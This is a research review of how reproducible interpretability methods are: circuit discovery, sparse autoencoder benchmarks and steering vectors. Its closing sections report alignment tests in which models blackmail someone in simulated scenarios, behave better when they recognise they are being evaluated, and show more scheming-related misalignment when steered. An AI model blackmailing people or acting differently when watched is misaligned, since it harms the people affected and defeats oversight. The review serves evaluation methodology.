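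Choices like this add candidate results that the reader doesn't know about. A researcher who tries two prompt templates, two scoring rules and five seeds has 20 results to choose from, even if the paper describes only one. Readers can't correct for the winner's curse without knowing how many results there were. Adding data until the result looks good has a similar effect. Hu and Tang ran four more seeds of one experiment after seeing the first four, and chose a one-sided test after seeing all eight. They disclose both decisions and call the combined results exploratory. Without that disclosure, the p-values would have looked convincing.

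Testing on new questions will show whether an evaluation choice raised a score only by luck, but not whether it consistently favours a particular model. In Hasan and Lwowski's study, for example, a closest-spelling rule added 21 points to Pixtral-12B's score. A researcher who picked that rule because it helped would see nearly the same advantage on new questions. To detect the advantage, someone has to run the other defensible configurations as well, which is the idea behind multiverse analysis.

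## Does a circuit depend on the settings used to find it?

Researchers who search a model for a circuit must also choose among many reasonable settings. Several groups have repeated such searches with other prompts or settings and usually found a different circuit. But two circuits may describe the same computation equally well, so a difference between them doesn't prove that either is wrong.

### How researchers find a circuit

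Suppose researchers want to know how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The keys on the table", it should prefer "are" to "is". A typical search works like this:

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and on a corrupted one, such as "The key on the table", and store the activations from both runs. The researchers choose the wording and the type of corruption. Some add random noise instead of changing a word.
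2. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the activation that one component passes to another. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The replacement can be the value from the corrupted run, an average over many prompts, or zero.
3. Measure how much the preference for "are" changes. If it falls from 3.0 to 1.8, this connection has an effect of −1.2 on this prompt. The researchers can measure the preference in probabilities or in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.
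4. Repeat this for every connection and many pairs of prompts, then combine each connection's effects, usually by taking the mean but sometimes the median.
5. Keep the connections with the largest effects, positive or negative. The researchers choose how many to keep.

The exact version of this search is slow. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 156 components and 32,491 connections between them. Testing every connection with two runs per prompt would take about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Many researchers use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP) instead. EAP measures how fast the preference changes when an activation changes slightly, then multiplies that rate by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. This works badly if the rate changes between those two activations, so a variant called EAP-IG averages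 the rate at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. Another method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and puts back any whose removal changes the output too much.

Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap (the Jaccard index), the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have ten connections each and share six, 14 different connections appear in total, so the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Differences in size also lower the overlap. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, their overlap is only 0.10.

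### Searching again with other prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits vary with the prompts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used subject–verb agreement and two other standard tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Ana". In Greater-Than, it has to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year.

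In GPT-2 small, a connection's exact effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds a lot of noise. Averaging over prompts removes much of it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has an error of about 10%. That is small for the strongest connections, but it can easily change which of many similar connections are included in the circuit.

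For each model and task, Méloux and colleagues then made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement. A typical dataset of this kind leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. They searched each one with EAP-IG and calculated the average overlap between the resulting circuits:

| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not listed | 0.67 | 1.00 |
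| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The average score is 0.56. The perfect score for GPT-2 small is misleading, because that circuit seems to consist of a single connection. Without that circuit, the average is 0.50. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and none of the remaining circuits in the table reaches that.

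Some of these circuits also described the model poorly. The Llama circuits gave a different output from the full model on 66–69% of IOI prompts and 75–80% of agreement prompts, compared with 8–11% for GPT-2 small. The low overlap between the Llama circuits may mean that the search failed, not that Llama has many working circuits for these tasks. The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence of instability, because their output differed from the full model's on only 21% of prompts, yet their overlap was just 0.33 to 0.42.

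Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On Greater-Than, two searches of the instruction-tuned Llama model combined the effects differently and used different replacements. One found 28 connections and the other 10, with only three in common (an overlap of 0.09). The two circuits matched the full model about equally well.

Circuits found with different settings still came from the same small part of the model. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them.

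### Does rewording the prompts change the circuit?

When Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts, the average overlap between circuits was about 0.8. They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But these tests seem to have differed from the resampling test in some other way too, because the Llama circuits for IOI now differed from the full model on only 15–22% of prompts. The overlap may be higher partly because the circuits matched the model more closely.

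Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, conclude instead that part of the instability under resampling comes from the approximation, and that better methods can reduce it. Their scoring method, CEAP, accounts for the fact that an activation may change more in some steps between the two inputs than in others. The circuits CEAP found on separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

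Even with better scoring, circuits still depended on how the prompts were worded. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups barely overlapped. If each of Méloux and colleagues' paraphrased datasets mixed many templates, averaging would have hidden such groups, which might explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in countless ways. Changing a model's behaviour through a circuit found with one template may therefore not work with another.

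Circuits are more stable when researchers describe them in less detail. For circuits defined as sets of components instead of connections, *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds in several model families. But such circuits may not be specific to one task. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), component-level circuits for different tasks overlap heavily, and disabling one harms performance on other tasks as much as on its own. Disabling circuits made of individual neurons harmed performance on their own task far more than on others, but few of those neurons recurred across examples of the task.

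### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach compatible conclusions. This matters if companies use circuits as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Mahale ran a multiverse analysis of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, trying every combination of defensible choices. The choices were the search method, the replacement, the type of corruption, the measure of behaviour, the threshold for circuit size, the wording, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

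Mahale preregistered 18,480 analyses, but one of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the preregistered threshold in 8,279 of these. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 remaining circuits into a short statement of where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Two of these analyses drawn at random give different statements 73% of the time. With nine possible statements, the maximum rate of disagreement is 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" for 28%. Mahale's loosest standard for usable evidence required one statement to account for at least 80%.

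Fixing the measure of behaviour lowered the disagreement from 73% to 59%. Fixing any other single choice lowered it by at most 3 percentage points. But the replacement and the type of corruption interacted, and their combination accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. Fixing both at once might remove much more disagreement than fixing either alone.

Circuit size explains a lot of the disagreement. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and the median overlap between them was 0.04. In nearly half of all pairs, the sizes differed so much that the overlap could not have exceeded 0.04 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. A small circuit in the late layers could be the last part of a large circuit that lies mostly in the early layers, so the two most common statements may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other.

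To deal with this, Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the size part of the statement. The analyses then gave different results for the layers in 27% of pairs. This average includes many very large circuits, whose results always matched. A circuit of 10,000 connections covers almost a third of the model, so the results for two circuits of that size are almost certain to match. With the full statement, results differed in between 34% and 58% of pairs at every size up to 2,000 connections.

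The circuits were more stable than chance. Pairs of real circuits led to different statements about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of connections of the same size. The difference comes from circuits with up to 200 connections, because very large random sets include every component and always lead to the same statement.

This is one author's study of one small model and one task. The threshold discarded over half of the analyses, including 78% of those that measured how well the circuit works alone but almost none of those that measured how much the model loses without it. As a result, the second measure accounts for 52% of the results, although Mahale used it in only a quarter of the planned analyses. We can't tell from this study how often two careful analysts would disagree, because they would probably reject many of the circuits that passed the threshold.

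### Can two different circuits both be right?

Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard (2025) had already found that explanations of a network need not be unique. They trained tiny networks on logical functions, listed every possible explanation of each one, and found many circuits that made no errors and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Language models also have redundant parts. When researchers disable an important attention head, other heads often compensate. If either of two connections is enough for the task, a circuit search can drop one and keep the other, and a small change in the prompts may change which one it keeps.

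Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, make the strongest case that such differences can be harmless. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D", some other words and "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". For each model, they ran the search three times with words from each of four frequency levels and three times with a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

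Circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency level had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. But when Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the prompts from a repeated search, it kept 99–102% of its accuracy. Connections that appeared at only one frequency level helped with words at other levels 81–97% as much as with words at their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach 99% of the full circuit's accuracy.

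They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests correctly found that the circuits for the two rules did different things.

The result depends somewhat on the replacement values. With average activations instead of values from the corrupted run, connections specific to one frequency level helped with other words only 66% as much in the largest model. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because the difference was not statistically significant and the circuits worked less well in this test, but it makes specialisation more plausible than the main result suggests.

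Mahale argues that the circuits in the 15,840 analyses are not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. This means two circuits succeeded on the same prompts barely more often than expected by chance.

This test includes many circuits that barely work. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest ones were right about half the time, about the same as guessing between two names. Comparing circuits this poor can't establish whether there are several good explanations. The most accurate circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, but their kappa was also below 0.05.

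Makou and colleagues report similar agreement, 78–93% in the four larger models, and take it as evidence for a shared mechanism. But their circuits were right 88–96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies may have found much the same pattern among accurate circuits and measured it differently. Unrelated mistakes could mean that the circuits work differently, or only that each search left out different minor connections.

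Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search settings fixed and changed the prompts, while Mahale changed the settings, so both could be right if repeating one good search gives interchangeable circuits and changing the method often gives worse ones. Makou and colleagues' comparison of methods supports this. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits were right only 2–15% of the time, far less often than ACDC's circuits of the same size. A better test of Mahale's argument would use several methods and more than one task, and compare only circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well.

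### Which circuits reproduce the model well?

Selecting a circuit requires a measure of *faithfulness*, or how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

In a recent study, Makou and colleagues used a strict test that kept only the connections the search had selected and replaced all others. Most circuit studies use a more lenient test, which keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit. For the connections that all five conditions shared in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 85 points higher in the lenient test. A researcher who used only the lenient test could conclude that these connections explain nearly everything, when they explain little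 by themselves.

*CircuitKIT* reports a similar conflict between two measures. All 12 of its circuits recovered at least 91% of the behaviour by one measure. But when everything outside the circuit was set to zero instead, the search seemed to have failed on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The paper also reports that one search method found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) that was as faithful as the well-known one but shared no attention heads with it.

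But a circuit can get an extreme faithfulness score even when it behaves much like the full model. A common score divides the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts by the change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.005 and the circuit's by 0.105, the score is 21, where 1 is perfect, even though the two changes differ by only 0.1. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores on individual prompts usually occurred when the full model's output barely changed. The large variation between prompts that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported is therefore weaker evidence against circuits than it seems.

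### Can a different GPU change the result?

Small rounding differences between GPUs can change a model's written answers and affect experiments on its activations. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied swaps like the one in step 2 above. A swap can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never normally uses, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence about how the model works. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four models and tested whether several detectors could tell false successes from real ones. They scored the detectors by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

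Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 set-up on a different GPU with the same code and settings, and one detector's score fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The other five scores fell by 0.04 to 0.11. The number of false successes dropped from 246 of 1,024 successful swaps to 66 of 853, so the detectors were no longer scored on the same cases. Liu and Chen attribute the change to calculations that came out differently on the new GPU, including the training that finds directions for some of the swaps. In a related test that covered all swaps, successful or not, no detector's score changed by more than 0.05.

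The comparison covers a single set-up and doesn't include a second run on the original GPU, so we can't tell how much of the change would have occurred anyway. The result is a good reason to average over many set-ups, as Liu and Chen do in their main results, but we can't use it to estimate how much hardware affects circuit searches. Mahale ran all the analyses in one computing environment, so we can't estimate the effect of hardware from that study either.

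### What is known about larger models?

Very little of this evidence comes from models with more than 3 billion parameters. Liu and Chen's largest model has about 7 billion, but they did not search it for circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes keeping only the connections that recur across many settings. It tested this idea on short factual prompts in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and says that whether it works in larger models is an open question.

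The trend with model size is also hard to interpret. In Makou and colleagues' study, the largest model's circuits overlapped less than the smallest model's, but they also contained only 2.8% of all connections, compared with 31% for the smallest. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the connections overlap by about p/(2 − p) on average, which is 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.014 for the largest. The largest model's circuits were therefore more alike relative to chance, with 27 times the random overlap compared with four times for the smallest model's.

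Other results suggest that larger models have more alternative routes. The connections that appeared in all five conditions gave 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest Pythia model but only 14% in the largest. If this trend continues, a single search of a much larger model would find only one of many possible circuits. But the five models also differ in number of layers and heads and in how well they do the task, so Makou and colleagues can't isolate the effect of size.

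Researchers can also build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and connections. Makou and colleagues don't know whether these circuits are any closer to being unique. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neuron-level circuits, which were specific to their task but not consistent across it.

Mahale has preregistered a smaller version of the grid on Pythia-160M. That will test whether the result holds in another model family, but not whether it holds at a larger scale. Outside researchers can't run such a test on closed frontier models, because swapping activations requires access to a model's internals.

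## Do sparse autoencoder and steering results hold under other tests?

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get a list of features, then score the list's quality. They can also use a feature's direction as a steering vector. Retraining the SAE may change the list, rerunning the test may change the score, and a vector that steers one model may fail on another.

### How researchers train and score an SAE

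An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train together. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in a model's activations x and sets small results to zero. The decoder stores a direction for each feature and uses these directions to rebuild x.

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers can't check the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds against a correct list. They rely on indirect tests, and most use a collection called SAEBench. Chanin (2026) audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

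Sparse probing trains a simple classifier, such as one that recognises French text, on only the one or five most informative features. High accuracy suggests that the SAE represents the concept in a few features. The original test uses five datasets, and a newer version called sae-probes uses 113. In automated interpretation, one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict which texts will activate the feature. RAVEL tests whether changing some features alters one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

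The last two tests disable features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to recognise professions from biased examples, where all the doctors might be men, for example. The test disables the features most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) disables the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and measures how much more its accuracy drops than that of the classifiers for other professions.

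### Does retraining give the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can end with different features. In Paulo and Belrose's best-known example, SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features when trained with different random seeds, as Chanin notes.

The other 70% aren't necessarily false, because two different descriptions can be equally good, as with circuits. For example, one SAE may have a single feature for legal language where another has separate features for contracts and court rulings, and both may describe the activations well. But a researcher who finds a legal-language feature in one SAE can't conclude that the model itself has exactly that unit. Nor does the lack of a deception feature show that the model doesn't represent deception.

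The set of active features can also change unexpectedly within one SAE. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on the word "shovel" should stay active, and some features for "yellow" should also become active. The researchers built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each, and measured the share of the noun's original features that became inactive when adjectives were added.

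Bolik and colleagues found that the set of active features changed in ways that didn't match how much the concept changes for a human reader. In a simpler test with made-up activations, wide enough SAEs did behave as expected, so the problem isn't built into every SAE. (It is built into those that always keep the same number of features active, because each new feature has to push out an old one.)

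The SAE may not cause all of this. When a language model processes "shovel" after "yellow", its activations on "shovel" reflect both words. If the model's representation of the shovel changes, an accurate SAE's active features must change too. In another experiment, mainly on the small model Gemma 3 270M, the similarity between two words' feature sets tracked the similarity between the model's internal representations of them more closely than it tracked human judgements of how typical an item is of its category. Whether the cause is the SAE or the model, it is risky to treat a list of active features as a list of the concepts in a sentence.

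### Does rescoring give the same score?

Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The SAE has 65,000 features and takes its input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows some of the results. The number after SCR or TPP is how many features the test disabled.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average | Smallest reliable gap |
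|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, "cause" score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
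| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how much the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ before a researcher can call one better at the 95% level. This threshold is 3.93 (2.78 × √2) times the standard deviation. The calculation uses 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The percentages in the fourth column make TPP look worse than it is. With ten features disabled, its noise was 39% of the average, but that average was only 0.025, so even a little noise is a large percentage of it. The last column is a fairer comparison. RAVEL's "cause" score has noise of only 2.8% of its average, yet it needs nearly as large a gap as TPP with 50 features disabled.

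Most of these tests are therefore repeatable enough to detect a difference of a few hundredths. They also seem reproducible. For a smaller SAE on the same layer, Chanin's averages were within 0.012 of all but one of SAEBench's published scores. The exception was SCR with 500 features, where Chanin's average was 0.042 lower, about one standard deviation.

### Does the score track quality?

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. More training should make an SAE better, so Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them during training. Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs with 500 features disabled. With ten disabled, the usual setting, TPP rose slightly for all four and SCR fell for two.

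The decline doesn't quite support Chanin's inference that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, because the trends leave out the first 100 million tokens. In a separate check with ten features disabled, an SAE with random weights scored almost zero on both SCR and TPP. Researchers can therefore use these tests to distinguish a working SAE from a meaningless one, but the tests aren't reliable enough to show which of two good SAEs is slightly better.

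For a more direct test, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions, and trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each. Here there is an answer key. One measure of an SAE's true quality is how closely its directions match the real ones, on average, after pairing each with its best counterpart. When sparse probing tested for features that the SAEs should have learned, its scores had a Spearman correlation of between 0.48 and 0.87 with this measure. The correlations for the other two tests depended heavily on how many features they disabled:

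| Features disabled | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 500 features disabled, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. TPP did best with 500 disabled, but at that setting its score fell during training on the real model and correlated negatively (−0.49) with a second measure of true quality, which checks whether features activate at the right times. So neither test has a setting that passes every check. Even at its best setting, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

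Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with quality changed from 0.90 to −0.10 between versions of the artificial data. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation among five items can easily move that far by chance. The artificial data also can't be used to test automated interpretation or RAVEL, which need real language.

A researcher who wants to steer with a feature needs its direction to be right, but sae-probes, the most reliable test in the audit, can't detect whether it is. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a real SAE, so that every feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation hardly changed, because these tests depend only on when features are active. SCR, TPP and RAVEL's "disentangle" score all fell sharply.

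### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers mostly want to compare small changes to a design. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three seeds. This type of SAE also learns to rebuild the activations from smaller subsets of its features. The variants differed only in how many subset sizes they used at each training step.

SAEBench gives 34 scores for each SAE, counting different settings of the same test separately. For each score, Chanin split the variation into differences between variants, between seeds and between stages of training. Differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores. Pure noise would reach that 20% level less than once in 1,000 tries. Four of the seven are basic statistics, such as the reconstruction error and the share of features that are ever active. Only three come from the tests described above: sae-probes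 with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL's "disentangle" score.

The four variants may be about equally good, in which case a test isn't at fault for failing to separate them. But even among scores that had the same winner for all three seeds, the winner differed between scores. The variant with one subset size had the lowest reconstruction error for every seed, while the variant with two had the highest sae-probes score with five features. For nine of the 34 scores, each seed had a different winner. Chanin points out that this would happen often if the winners were random (the probability is 38% for a single score), so it illustrates the problem but isn't separate evidence for it.

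When Chanin compared four SAEs with larger differences in design, the rankings from different scores were much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar variants. Published improvements to SAEs are often small, so if a developer trains each version once and reports one of the noisier scores, the apparent improvement may be due only to the random seed.

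### The AxBench reversal

To steer with an SAE, a researcher sets one feature's strength to a chosen value α and leaves everything else unchanged, including the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the feature had strength f and its direction in the decoder is d, the activations change from x to x + (α − f)d. The added term, (α − f)d, is a steering vector.

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether steering can bring a concept such as baseball into a model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. On AxBench, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model to include the concept worked much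 better than any of the steering methods tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result didn't do SAEs justice. They used Gemma-2-9B and the same kind of instructions and ratings, but changed several other things:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of feature labels | A language model | Tags that people gave to Stack Exchange posts |
| Choice of features | Features with existing labels | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag in each forum |
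| Steering strength | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |
| Active features per token | More | About 10 |

To match features to tags, they calculated how often each feature was active in each post, then measured how well this predicted the post's tags. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, and used a separate measure to remove features that seemed likely to have little effect on the model's output.

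SAE steering then did much better. In several forums, its scores were about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. It still did worse than prompting, though the gap nearly closed on the rating for including the concept. The claim in the paper's full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" therefore doesn't hold for prompting, the simplest baseline.

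The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair either. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the AxBench paper, which tested it on different concepts. Prompting also improved when they switched to their new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have improved too.

### What changed the result?

When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and kept the original labels, their results largely matched AxBench's weak ones, so a change of software or judge probably wasn't responsible.

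The choice of features seems to matter. With the original labels for both groups, the features the new method picked steered better than random ones, even without the filter for effects on the output. That filter helped only modestly. Using sparser SAEs made little difference, although earlier work had suggested it would.

The separate strengths may also have helped. Suppose one feature works best at a strength of 150 and another at 400. At a shared strength of 275, the first might produce garbled text, which scores zero for fluency, and the second might not bring in the concept, which also scores zero. Jørgensen and Hansen's ablations covered only sparsity and the output filter, so we don't know how much of the gain came from using separate strengths.

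The judge made some mistakes that counted against steering. In one case, a feature labelled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The judge scored the output zero for concept inclusion. A trial with Danish students found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another, but it was too small to settle the question.

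### Could selection explain the gain?

Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature, so luck could have inflated the best score. To avoid this, they used cross-validation, choosing each feature's strength on three quarters of the 20 instructions, scoring it on the remaining quarter, and repeating this with different splits. They also tuned the matching method only on layer 32 and seven of the 11 forums. Steering improved at layer 17 too, although they hadn't used that layer for tuning. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain.

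But selection also changed what the result means. AxBench measured how well SAE features steer when a researcher takes them with their existing labels. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the features that best matched some tag, out of 131,000, and then tested whether those features could steer. Both results can be true. A researcher can probably find some feature that clearly controls a model's output, but the SAE may have no good feature for the particular concept they need, even if the 50 best matches have a high average.

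The reversal also applies to only one model so far. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B, they didn't manage to steer it well.

### Why steering works in some places and fails in others

How well other steering methods work also depends on the model. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original studies had used only a handful. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse. Not all three methods add a vector to the activations, so we can't infer from this how often steering vectors fail. The results are still a good reason to distrust a steering result from one or two models.

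Results also vary between prompts for the same model. Suppose a politeness vector raises a politeness rating by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 point on 30 others. The average gain of 1.1 points looks like success, even though the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on 30 prompts.

One cause is that such a vector averages the differences between polite and impolite replies across many pairs. The average works well if these differences all point in roughly the same direction. If politeness has a different direction in complaints than in requests, the average may work poorly for both. A researcher can check for this before steering by measuring how closely the individual differences align with their average.

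Vectors built from different wordings of the same prompt can also point in clearly different directions and steer the model about equally well. So a vector that works may not be the model's only direction for politeness, just as a working circuit may not be the only one.

### A steering vector about bookshelves

Steering matters for safety testing because some models behave better when they recognise they are being tested. To find out how a model would behave without that recognition, researchers subtract a vector for "this is an evaluation" and repeat the test. Anthropic did this with one of its own models. According to the model's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention being tested less often. Other evaluation vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

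In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated the experiment on GLM-5, an open model, using a simulated scenario in which the model has a chance to blackmail someone. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the team made some vectors from texts about evaluation and deployment, as Anthropic had, and others from pairs of sentences unrelated to either. One pair differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or bottom shelf.

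The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation vector. GLM-5 typically blackmailed someone when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it often wrote that it was in an evaluation and didn't blackmail anyone. The team also tested mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't simply broken the model. The effects didn't always grow steadily with the strength of the vector, which makes it harder to use a steered model to estimate an upper limit on bad behaviour.

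Smith's article is labelled as AI-generated and doesn't give the blackmail rates or the number of runs, so the finding is best treated as a warning rather than a measurement. If the team tried many unrelated vectors and the bookshelf vector was the most extreme, some of its effect may be luck. The same applies to Anthropic's result, since that vector had the largest effect of several.

The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them. That seems right. The evaluation vector may still work for the intended reason, but a large effect isn't enough to show this, because an unrelated vector can have a large effect too.

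### What a control vector must rule out

The simplest alternative explanation for a steering result is that adding any vector of the same length would change the model's behaviour. Adding a random vector of that length tests this, but it is a weak control. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, so a random vector barely moves the activations along any particular direction that the model uses.

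A vector made from real sentences is a harder test than a random one because it lies along directions in which the model's activations actually vary. This may be why Anthropic's random controls had so little effect and the bookshelf vector had so much. However, the passage Ivanov quotes doesn't explain how Anthropic made its controls, and the two experiments used different models. For a fair comparison, an unrelated vector should be made by the same procedure as the intended one, have the same length, be applied at the same layers and be tested with both signs.

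A researcher who wants to claim a specific effect at the usual 5% level needs about 20 unrelated vectors as controls, and has to choose the intended vector before seeing the results. If the intended vector is no different from the unrelated ones, it has a 1 in 3 chance of having the largest effect with only two controls, and a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, with 20.

A vector chosen as an unrelated control can also turn out to be related. Steering GLM-5 toward the top shelf made it talk about being evaluated, so the bookshelf vector may partly overlap with the model's direction for evaluation, perhaps because such bare example sentences resemble test material. A researcher could check by steering with only the part of the bookshelf vector v that is at right angles to the evaluation vector u, which is v − (v·u / u·u)u. If this remainder still changes the rate of blackmail, steering can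 affect blackmail by some other route. If it doesn't, the bookshelf vector was a bad control and the evaluation vector's effect looks more credible.

Steering with vectors for related concepts tests only whether an effect is specific to one of them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) used SAE features to steer the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Features related to scheming and features related to sycophancy made the model more aware of being evaluated by similar amounts. Testing only the scheming features might have suggested a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness. The similar effects could mean that both concepts are linked to evaluation awareness, or that many kinds of features would raise it. Only steering with unrelated features can distinguish between these explanations.

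The effect of a steering vector made by subtracting one concept from another also has two possible explanations. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector that contrasts an automated grader with a human reviewer. Steering a model toward the automated side increased misaligned behaviour, which could have come from adding the automated grader or from removing the human. Steering away from the human with a second vector, for a human grader, didn't increase misalignment, so the increase probably came from adding the automated grader.

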